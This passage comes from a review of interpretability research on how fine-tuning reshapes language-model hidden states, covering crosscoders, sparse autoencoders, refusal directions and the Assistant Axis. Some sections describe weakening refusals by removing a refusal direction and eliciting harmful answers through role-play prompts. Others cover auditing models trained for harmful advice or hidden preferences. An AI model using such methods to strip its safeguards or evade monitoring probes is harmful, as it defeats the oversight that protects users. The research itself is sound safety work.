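Gradient descent tends to produce such an update when the training texts all have the same topic. A step on one example changes W by −ηgxᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. This is a rank-one update with b = −ηg and a = x. If every text is about baking cakes, the gradients share a component, because moving the output towards cakes lowers the loss on every text. The inputs also contain the shared offset. Summed over many examples, the updates therefore contain a large rank-one part that adds the cake direction whenever the offset is present. The offset is also present in texts about football, where adding the cake direction would raise the loss, but the training data contain no such texts.

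In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for constant shifts in the hidden states of 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. The original models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the fine-tuned models had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a game in which they kept a word secret, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

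The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, subtracted the hidden states at the middle layer, and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five token positions. To interpret an average difference, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token, and noted which tokens became likely. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Adding the difference to a model's hidden states also moved its output toward the fine-tuning data. When they did this to the cat model, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista with text about cats.

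As an overall test, they gave these results to GPT-5 and let it send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the models use the shift, by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's hidden states along the average difference with the original model's component. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested, so the shift helps the models predict those texts. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of the three models, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model, it rose slightly, by about as much as when they replaced the component along comparison vectors.

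Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one ordinary text for every ten narrow ones made a clear difference, and when the amounts were equal, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. That fits the gradient argument, because varied examples push the output in different directions, and their contributions to a constant shift mostly cancel. Fine-tuning can therefore move the hidden states substantially even when the average difference is small. Researchers need other tools, such as crosscoders, to find shifts that depend on the text. They often use narrowly trained models as stand-ins for ordinary post-training, and Minder and colleagues warn that this may make the effects of post-training look easier to detect than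 they are.

### Rank, size and the share of weights changed

An update's rank does not depend on how many weights it changes. Adding 0.01 to every diagonal entry of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns changes only 0.02% of the weights, but the update has full rank and can move the output in any direction. A rank-one update usually changes every weight in the matrix, yet it moves the output only along the single direction b.

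Developers choose the rank of a LoRA update in advance, but the rank of a full fine-tuning update has to be measured. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produces full-rank updates but leaves 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas SFT leaves only 6% to 15% unchanged.

These percentages depend on how one counts changes. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two to three significant digits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged after rounding, although the same addition would change a weight of 0.01. A count that ignores changes smaller than 0.00001 can also miss changes to very small weights.

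*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. By that standard, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 19%. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed changes up to a fixed threshold of 0.00001 and got higher figures for the same models. It reports 77% unchanged for DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, and 70% for DeepCoder, a programming model, compared with 54% and 46% in *The Path Not Taken*.

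When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Reinforcement learning seems to change many weights by amounts too small for the storage format to record. An SFT update can also be sparser than a reinforcement learning update. In Wu and colleagues' table, one SFT model kept 60% of its weights unchanged, while one reinforcement learning model kept only 47%. A sparse update can still change every coordinate of the output, because changing one weight in each row of the matrix is enough.

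Separate runs of reinforcement learning change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point on different data. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by at least one model in a pair were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Wu and colleagues compared two other pairs of models and found that the changes were unrelated, with a cosine between updates close to zero in nearly every layer. Both results can hold because two updates can change the same weights and still be perpendicular, as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) are.

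Random vectors with millions of entries usually have cosines near zero, so near-zero cosines are weak evidence that the runs found different solutions. The merging experiments give stronger evidence. When Wu and colleagues combined the weights of two reinforcement learning models, accuracy on school mathematics fell below the average of the two, whereas combining two SFT models raised accuracy.

The best figures for the size of the weight change come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In *ISO*, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured the change in the model's singular values relative to both the weights and the whole update. Together, these ratios imply that reinforcement learning changed the weights by a few tenths of one per cent of their overall size. The same calculation for the preceding SFT stage gives somewhere between 3% and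 30%.

The singular values accounted for about 2% of the change under reinforcement learning and 32% under SFT. A random update to a square matrix with 1,536 rows would put about 1/√1536, or 2.6%, of its size into the singular values, so the 2% does not show that reinforcement learning protects them. Zhu and colleagues found reinforcement learning close to this kind of random baseline.

A full-rank update can be close to a low-rank one if a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest. *GeoRA* (2026) describes the space of reinforcement learning updates as highly compressible in this sense. In the part of each matrix that its method selects for updating, a few leading components account for most of the spectrum, while the spectrum of random sparse noise is fairly flat. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Schulman that even rank-one LoRA can match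 full training in reinforcement learning.

### Depth

Early studies found that fine-tuning mainly affects the later layers. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) clustered the hidden states of three pretrained models before and after fine-tuning on three tasks. The later layers moved towards task-specific concepts, while the earlier layers kept the general concepts from pretraining.

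*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar division in Llama and Mistral models that answered multiple-choice exam questions. Fine-tuning made the hidden states in the second half of the network cluster more sharply by answer. Putting five solved examples in the prompt instead made the states in the first half cluster by subject. Fine-tuning also changed the first half, raising the intrinsic dimension near the middle of Llama 3 8B from 14 to 21.

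In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model, on 2,000 examples of each task, then compared the hidden states for the same texts before and after at three depths.

| Task | Cosine at layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference between sentences | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
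| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |

Even cosines this close to 1 can correspond to a sizeable shift in the hidden state. The distance between two vectors of equal length is √(2 − 2 × cosine) times that length, so a cosine of 0.996 corresponds to a shift of 9% of the state's length, and a cosine of 0.960 to a shift of 28%.

The shifts were also simpler in the early layers. After subtracting the average shift, Chopra found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variance at layer 7, depending on the task. The early shifts thus resembled those of a rank-one update, although training had not limited the rank. At layer 22, the largest share for any direction Chopra singled out was between 17% and 33%.

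Shifts accumulate in the residual stream, so a large shift in the late layers does not mean that the late weights changed most. If every layer added the same shift, the total after layer 22 would be about three times the total after layer 7. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the weights by similar amounts at all depths, except for the embeddings and the output matrix, which it changed little. SFT, unlike reinforcement learning, also changed the output matrix substantially.

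A change can also show up in a different layer from the one where training has to make it. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on calendar sums, such as naming the month that comes four months after June, with a LoRA update in only one of its 32 layers. With an update in any of the first 15 layers, the model correctly answered 95% to 100% of a set of harder questions that were not in the training data, compared with 28% for the original model. Updates in later layers barely helped. The model adds the two numbers at about layer 18, so by then it was apparently too late to correct the inputs to the sum.

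### Fitting new entities into an existing map

Fine-tuning often has to add something that the pretraining text did not mention, such as a person or a place. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied this with small transformers trained only on geometry problems about 5,075 real cities. The training data identified the cities by code numbers and gave the answers to seven kinds of question, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three, but it never included coordinates. A model trained on all seven kinds arranged its hidden states in the shape of a world map.

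Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of one kind of question that included them, mixed with some of the original data. The model could use the new cities in the other tasks as well after training on angles, but only for distances after training on distances.

Training on two kinds of question did not solve the problem, and when one of the two was distance, the model did worse than if it had been trained on only the better of the two. Park also fitted a linear probe for position on 4,000 of the real cities and applied it to the invented ones. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the model had been trained on distances. A model that had the invented cities in its pretraining data placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the ocean did not cause the errors.

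Park hypothesizes that training on distances stores the new cities outside the shared map. Suppose the map occupies the first two coordinates, which all seven tasks use, and the distance task also uses a third. An update along b = (1, 2, 0) moves a new city on the map, where every task can use the change. Moving the city along b = (0, 0, 2) instead can lower the loss on distance questions just as well, but it doesn't help the other tasks.

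The model's answers before fine-tuning did not reveal this difference between the tasks. One hint came from models trained from scratch on a single task, where training on distance had produced the representation least like the others. Park describes this link as correlational, and the models are far simpler than a language model. The experiment does show that new entities may not join the model's map of old ones, even when that map is orderly. A probe fitted to the old map may then fail on the new entities even though the model can answer some questions about them.

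### Training only the geometry

In most of these studies, researchers examine the geometry after training has changed the model's behaviour. To test whether the geometry causes the behaviour, researchers in two 2026 experiments changed the geometry first, training hidden states towards a particular shape with no loss term on the model's output.

#### Parallel differences

Zeng and Wang (2026) used a guessing game in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. In each round, the model is shown a made-up word such as "baf", answers left or right, and is told how much money the answer earned. Occasionally, without notice, the correct answer to every word reverses. A model that infers the reversal from its first mistake can get the next word right, while one that has learned each word separately has to relearn them all. Llama and Qwen models showed this inference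 in 16.2% of sessions.

The geometric training sorts hidden states into eight groups by the current rule, the answer and the reward. If the groups are pictured as the corners of a cube, four edges connect groups that differ only in the rule. The training makes these edges parallel, like the differences between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" and for "man" and "woman". It does the same for the four edges where only the answer differs and the four where only the reward differs.

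After this training, the models showed inference in 43.2% of sessions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the game raised the figure to 76.1% and made the edges for the rule closer to parallel. The geometric training raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when applied to the higher layers and by 17 when applied to the middle layers. The 5-point gain in the lower layers was not statistically reliable.

The result is good evidence that the geometry matters, but the training signal was not purely geometric. Sorting the hidden states into groups requires knowing which rule applied in each round, which is what the model has to infer.

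#### Ideal circles

Todd and colleagues included controls for this kind of information. To answer their questions about months, Llama first turns June into 6 and then adds 4. Feucht and colleagues had earlier found that Llama represents such numbers on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 5, for example, 3 and 8 would ideally be at the same point, but in the real model the points are scattered around their ideal positions.

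The researchers trained a rank-one LoRA update in layer 4 to move each number's average hidden state at layer 18 closer to its ideal position. They trained on sums up to 24 and tested on sums up to 96.

| Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% |
| Correct answers | 71.9% |
| Ideal circles | 73.3% |
| The model's own average positions, spread further apart | 61.9% |
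| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| Circles in randomly chosen planes | 28.4% |
| Ideal circles with the numbers shuffled | 10.2% |

Spreading the model's own positions further apart could gain about 26 of the 37 points gained with the ideal circles. The ideal shape accounts for the other 11. The figures for correct answers and ideal circles use each method's best settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings on a separate set of questions, both methods scored 62.8%.

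Both kinds of training made the circles cleaner, but patching suggests that this explains little of the improvement. Replacing the original model's coordinates in the trained planes with those of the fine-tuned model, while leaving the rest of the hidden state alone, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Replacing the coordinates along the 16 directions in which the original and fine-tuned models differed most raised it to 68.9% with states from the geometrically trained model, and to 65.5% with states from the one trained on correct answers.

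The shift from a rank-one update shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss depends only on the first coordinate of the hidden state, and training finds an update with b = (1, 3). Whenever the update moves the first coordinate by 1, it also moves the second by 3. If the model computes its answer from the second coordinate, performance improves, but copying only the first coordinate into the original model has no effect.

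In Llama, the 16 directions mainly encoded the sum. When Todd and colleagues averaged the patched values over all questions with the same sum, which removed any other information, accuracy was still above 60%. Averaging over questions with the same number of months to add gave accuracies of 38.5% for one model and 22.2% for the other. The geometric loss had applied only to the two numbers being added, so the better representation of the sum was a side effect.

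On a second task, patching gave the same result, but the result for the geometry was less favourable. The model had to break lines of text at a fixed width, and it represents the number of characters already in the line as a position along a helix. The original model missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. Training on correct line breaks reduced the error to 4.6 characters, and training only the helix reduced it to 7.3. Patching the helix from either trained model into the original reduced it only to 12.9.

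An ideal helix accounted for 93% of the variance in the readings from the model trained on the helix, compared with 73% for the model trained on line breaks and 69% for the original. Yet the model trained on the helix made larger errors than the one trained on line breaks, so how closely a representation fits an ideal shape is a poor measure of how well a model performs the task. Training towards a known shape can improve behaviour, but much of the improvement may come from changes elsewhere in the hidden state.

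## Whether fine-tuning adds new concepts or reuses old ones

Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning mainly reuses directions already present in the base model's hidden states, changing which texts activate them and how strongly. A small share of directions may be new, but estimates of that share depend heavily on the tool researchers use to look for them. Anyone who monitors a chat model with probes or concept lists built on its base model can therefore miss whatever fine-tuning added.

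### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder first computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · h + cⱼ)

Here eⱼ is the vector that reads entry j from the hidden state, and cⱼ is a constant. The decoder then multiplies each entry's own vector dⱼ by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant vector b:

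ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most strengths at zero. The zeros can come from an L1 penalty, which raises the loss in proportion to the strengths, or from TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. To find out what an entry stands for, researchers look at the texts in which it is strongest.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, does the same for two models at once. It takes the hidden states that both models produce for the same text and computes a single strength fⱼ for each entry. Each entry has two decoder vectors, one for rebuilding the base model's hidden state and one for rebuilding the chat model's. If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base vector has nothing to rebuild and should shrink to zero. The relative norm compares the lengths of the two vectors:

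Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

The relative norm difference compares the lengths of a crosscoder entry's base and chat vectors. It is 0 if the chat vector is zero, 0.5 if the two are equally long, and 1 if the base vector is zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call an entry base-only if this value is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only entry can therefore have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

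### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only concepts

Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at the middle layer, using a dictionary of 73,728 entries. Their first crosscoder had the usual L1 penalty, which multiplies each entry's strength by the sum of its two vector lengths. It produced 53,569 shared entries, 1,437 base-only entries and 3,176 chat-only entries. Most of the chat-only entries were artefacts of the penalty, which can produce them in two ways.

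In complete shrinkage, the penalty pushes a useful base vector to zero. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 0.3 to the base model's hidden states and one of length 1 to the chat model's. The entry has strength 1 whenever the concept is present, and the penalty is 0.8 per unit of length. A base vector of length 0.3 would remove the error but add a penalty of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A base vector of zero leaves a squared error of 0.09 and no penalty, so it gives the lower loss. For the chat model, the best length is 0.6. The relative norm is then exactly 1, even though the base model represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength.

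In latent decoupling, two entries split a shared concept between them. If a concept has strength 2 and a vector of length 1 in both models, a single shared entry adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. A chat-only entry and a base-only entry with the same vector add 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1), which is also 4. Both solutions rebuild the hidden states equally well, so the loss is the same and does not favor the shared entry.

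To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues test whether the chat vector of a supposedly chat-only entry also fits the base model. They find the multiple β that minimises

Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ_chat − y‖²

over many texts, once with y taken from the base model and once from the chat model, and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

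For shrinkage, y is the part of the hidden state that the other entries leave unexplained. Its length in the example is 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. The chat vector has length 0.6, so the two values of β are 0.5 and 1.67. Their ratio is 0.3, which is the concept's true strength in the base model relative to the chat model. For decoupling, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the hidden state. In the second example, the base-only entry adds the concept to the base reconstruction at full strength, so the ratio is 1.

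The second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths across a batch of texts and doesn't penalize vector length. The base vector in the first example could then keep its full length of 0.3, which would lower the relative norm to 0.85. In the second example, a shared entry would use one active place instead of two. The next table counts entries with a relative norm of at least 0.9 and treats an entry as false if its ratio is above 0.6. The last two rows compare fine-tuned models with versions that were fine-tuned further.

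| Fine-tuned model | L1 entries | False | BatchTopK entries | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning by reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off of 0.9 also misses some candidates. Among the 3,176 entries with the highest relative norm in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. Those 301 are only 0.4% of the dictionary. For the reasoning model, neither crosscoder had any entries with both ratios below 0.2.

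### The concepts that survive

Many of Gemma's 134 remaining entries correspond to situations that come up in conversations with an assistant. Separate entries activate on requests for harmful instructions, on stereotypes, and on a refusal the model has already given. Others activate on false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, requests for a summary, or questions that need current information, such as today's gold price. About 40% are active mainly on the template tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

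Minder and colleagues tested whether these entries matter by adding the entries' chat vectors to the base model's hidden states and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the output probabilities were from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 top-ranked entries into two halves by relative norm. Near the start of the response, the half with higher norms closed 50% of the gap between the models, while the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with higher norms did no better than the other.

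However, the crosscoder did not capture the whole difference. Using all its entries closed 78% of the gap near the start of the response but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's hidden states that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it could. The 134 entries are therefore not a complete list of what chat training changed.

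Chat-only entries in a crosscoder are not necessarily new concepts, because a crosscoder doesn't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or made an old one active in different texts. In the L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only entry had vectors with a cosine above 0.9. In 60% of these pairs, the two entries were active mainly in different texts. Some of these pairs may well represent a single concept that kept its direction but became active in different texts after fine-tuning.

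### Old directions in new contexts

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Feature Drift* that chat training works mainly in this way. They built on *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, in which Kissane and colleagues (2024) reported that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually also works on the chat model. Galichin's team trained autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths, and applied them to the chat versions.

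Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%, so most of the increase came from the change of text. Unexplained variance rose very little in either step for the Qwen autoencoders, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data already included many conversations.

The autoencoder might reconstruct the chat model's hidden states well only because they are nearly identical to the base model's. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues selected the 13–17% of tokens for which the cosine between the two models' hidden states was below 0.9. The squared distance from the chat state to its reconstruction was still only 30–70% of the squared distance from the chat state to the base state. But the two states activated quite different entries. Of the entries active in at least one state, 10–50%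 were active in both. With 100 active entries per state, that is between 18 and 67 shared entries.

Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of reuse than it seems. Suppose the base dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning creates a concept along (0.6, 0.8). The base autoencoder can reconstruct the new direction perfectly by activating both old entries, which looks like reuse, even though a crosscoder trained on both models could give that direction its own entry and make it look like a new concept. A dictionary of 65,536 vectors, as in this study, allows a great many such combinations.

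Chat models have a refusal direction, and removing it from their hidden states makes them answer harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues tested how closely a combination of base-dictionary entries could match this direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They selected the 64 entries that responded most to harmful rather than harmless requests. The best weighted sum of those entries' vectors had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, well above the roughly 0.17 expected from 64 random directions in 2,304 dimensions. However, it left 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained.

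Even so, removing the rebuilt direction lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When the researchers instead selected the 64 entries by their response in the base model, only 5 were the same, and the direction built from them had little effect. Chat training had changed which old entries respond to harmful requests. It is still unclear whether the missing 74% is new or the method failed to find the right old entries.

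Fine-tuning can also suppress old concepts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a crosscoder analysis in which supervised training on worked reasoning repurposed entries shared by the base and fine-tuned models and suppressed entries found only in the base model. The paper links these changes to the loss of general abilities after such training.

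### Narrow fine-tuning

Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. They have a limited number of active entries, and the loss falls most when these describe the many things that both models share. For example, a shared entry that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is worth more than an exclusive one that lowers it by 1 in a single model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a second loss for the difference between the two hidden states:

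‖(h_tuned − h_original) − Σ fⱼ(dⱼ_tuned − dⱼ_original)‖²

The sum excludes the fifth of the dictionary reserved for shared concepts, so the remaining entries have to account for the difference. The training texts include responses from each model, and both models process all of them, so the effects of fine-tuning appear more often in the data.

Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models with narrow training, such as false facts about baking or harmful financial advice. In each model, they examined the three entries with the highest relative norms and found at least one that changed the trained behaviour when they steered along it. The best older crosscoder yielded such an entry in six of the ten. As a control, they compared two identical copies of a model and found no entry whose norm differed markedly between them. This was an easy test, since identical models have identical hidden states.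 A harder one would compare a model with a copy trained further on ordinary text.

Many of the directions also worked when used to steer the original model. For example, it correctly disagreed that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, but agreed after steering. Steering along the direction for harmful advice made it give such advice, and Kassem and colleagues take this as a sign that the capability was already present but inactive.

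The steering results are consistent with reuse but don't prove it. Fine-tuning changes the later layers only slightly, so a vector that makes the fine-tuned model talk about cakes will probably have a similar effect in the original model, even if the original never produces that vector itself. The exception was a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Steering its original along the recovered direction produced more talk of dogs and dolphins as well as cats, so the specific preference apparently depended on something that fine-tuning had changed elsewhere in the model.

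### Which directions transfer

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their post-trained versions without using learned dictionaries, and examines knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence separately. Its main example is Llama 3.1 8B, which it compares with the official assistant version (Instruct) and a separate version post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

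To locate **knowledge**, researchers gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from a true statement about Paris. If the answer moved from "false" towards "true", that position carried relevant information. The maps of important positions in the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher on nearly every dataset. The researchers set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, which probably raised the correlations by hiding small differences, but the main locations clearly stayed the same.

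Patching hidden states from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge usable and also develops new ones. This is some of the better evidence for new representations, because it doesn't depend on how a dictionary divides up the hidden states.

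For **truthfulness**, each model's direction was the average hidden state of true statements minus that of false ones. These directions were very similar in all three models. Over six datasets, a probe built on the base model classified the Instruct model's hidden states with 81–99% accuracy, within four percentage points of a probe built on Instruct itself. Steering Instruct with the base model's direction produced 66–90% of the largest possible change in its true-or-false answers, compared with 62–88% for Instruct's own direction.

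The same method gave a different result for **refusal**. The base model's refusal direction had low cosine similarity with those of both post-trained models. The table shows how often the models refused 100 harmful prompts with a refusal direction removed, and 100 harmless prompts with one added.

| Model | Source of the direction | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added |
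|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, but it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts. Transfer from chat models to base models is easier, since Kissane and colleagues had already steered base models with refusal directions from their chat versions. Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction. If the layer or position differed between models, that alone could have lowered the cosine similarities.

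The SFT direction worked quite well on Instruct, although different organisations had trained the two models from the same base. If each model had developed an entirely new direction, we would expect the two directions to be nearly perpendicular. Either both kinds of training drew on structure in the base model that its own refusal direction does not capture, or similar training examples produced similar directions.

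Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence without changing how it ranks possible next tokens. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. These neurons therefore can't explain why the models differ in confidence, and the study did not find the cause.

Fine-tuning can change a direction without removing the information it represents. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3 0.6B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. In both models, a linear probe perfectly ranked reasoning problems above factual questions, but the average cosine between the two models' directions was 0.45. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did nearly as well as the probes, so the direction may track little more than vocabulary. Still, a probe fitted before training could work poorly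 afterwards, even if a new probe would work perfectly.

### How far the answer depends on the tool

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve a fixed share of the dictionary for each model, so the number of exclusive entries is chosen in advance rather than measured. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two models. The reserved entries recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but they usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for safety audits, where missing a real difference is worse than a false positive. However, the extra false positives make the method a poor way to estimate how many concepts are new.

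Other results appear to show new concepts because the comparison lacks a proper baseline. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained autoencoders on the shifts that LoRA updates cause in Gemma 2 9B, then searched 16,384 entries from the base model for the closest match to each new entry. The median cosine between a new entry and its closest match was about 0.066, which Prasanth K interprets as a sign of distinct structure. However, the closest of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would also have a cosine of about 0.066. The median would be the same if many of the new entries had stayed close to their random starting values.

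Researchers sometimes fit a new autoencoder at each stage of fine-tuning and track how its entries move. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* finds that the entries also move when the autoencoder is retrained on an unchanged model. Only movement beyond the amount seen in this control can count as an effect of fine-tuning.

The case for reuse is strongest for truthfulness, because a direction from the base model can be used to both detect and steer it in the post-trained model. The case is also strong for the medical and reasoning models, in which the better crosscoder found no exclusive entries. The best candidates for new concepts are the knowledge representations that fail in the base model and the entries for chat situations. Refusal is an intermediate case. In Galichin and colleagues' experiment, a few old entries had little effect, and controlling refusal took at least 32, so chat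 training evidently did more than switch on a single refusal concept already in the base dictionary. Refusal therefore reuses old dictionary entries, but the direction that controls it could reasonably be called new.

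## Where post-training places the assistant's character and refusals

A base model can continue text in the voice of almost any character, from a tax adviser to a ghost in a story. Post-training makes it answer as one character, the helpful assistant. Recent studies suggest that this character is largely a position among characters the base model could already represent. They also suggest that conversations and further fine-tuning can move the model away from that position. Refusing harmful requests is part of the character, but researchers disagree about whether safety occupies a separate part of the model's representation space.

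### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters a model can play by asking Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. For each role, they combined five system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) with 240 questions, for example about people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether each of the 1,200 responses expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. A role vector is the average middle-layer hidden state over the tokens of the remaining responses. Some roles had two vectors, one from responses fully in character and one from responses in which the model still called itself an AI.

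Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components accounted for 70% of the variance among the role vectors, which had thousands of dimensions. The first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Roles had similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The later components were harder to interpret and differed more between models.

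The researchers then located the default assistant, using its answers to the same questions when it had no role to play. They measured its position on each component on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most extreme roles at the two ends. The assistant was only 0.03 from the nearer end on the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine, so of these ten components it was extreme only on the first. The study's design may have contributed to this result, because the data included responses in which the model still called itself an AI, and these make similarity to the assistant a larger source of variation.

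For Gemma, Lu and colleagues could also run the chat model's responses through the base model, and they found components nearly identical to the chat model's. The directions that distinguish these characters therefore probably existed before post-training. Because both models processed the same texts, the test shows that the base model represents the characters when it reads them, but it doesn't measure how readily the base model would play them.

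The Assistant Axis is the average hidden state of the default assistant minus the average vector for roles that the model plays fully in character. Its cosine with the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues steered the models in both directions along this axis. Unsteered models playing a lawyer or a debugger usually still call themselves AIs, but steering away from the assistant made them more likely to claim to be the character. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

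Steering towards the assistant made the models harder to manipulate. They were tested on 1,100 prompts that asked them to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the models gave harmful responses to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the harmful questions without a character to play. Steering reduced harmful responses significantly but increased refusals only slightly in some models. Most of the time, the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer, so the axis affects more than refusal.

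Lu and colleagues also took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helpful professions, and away from religious callings. They infer that post-training built the assistant mainly from helpful human characters and added further associations, such as being an AI.

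### A loose tether

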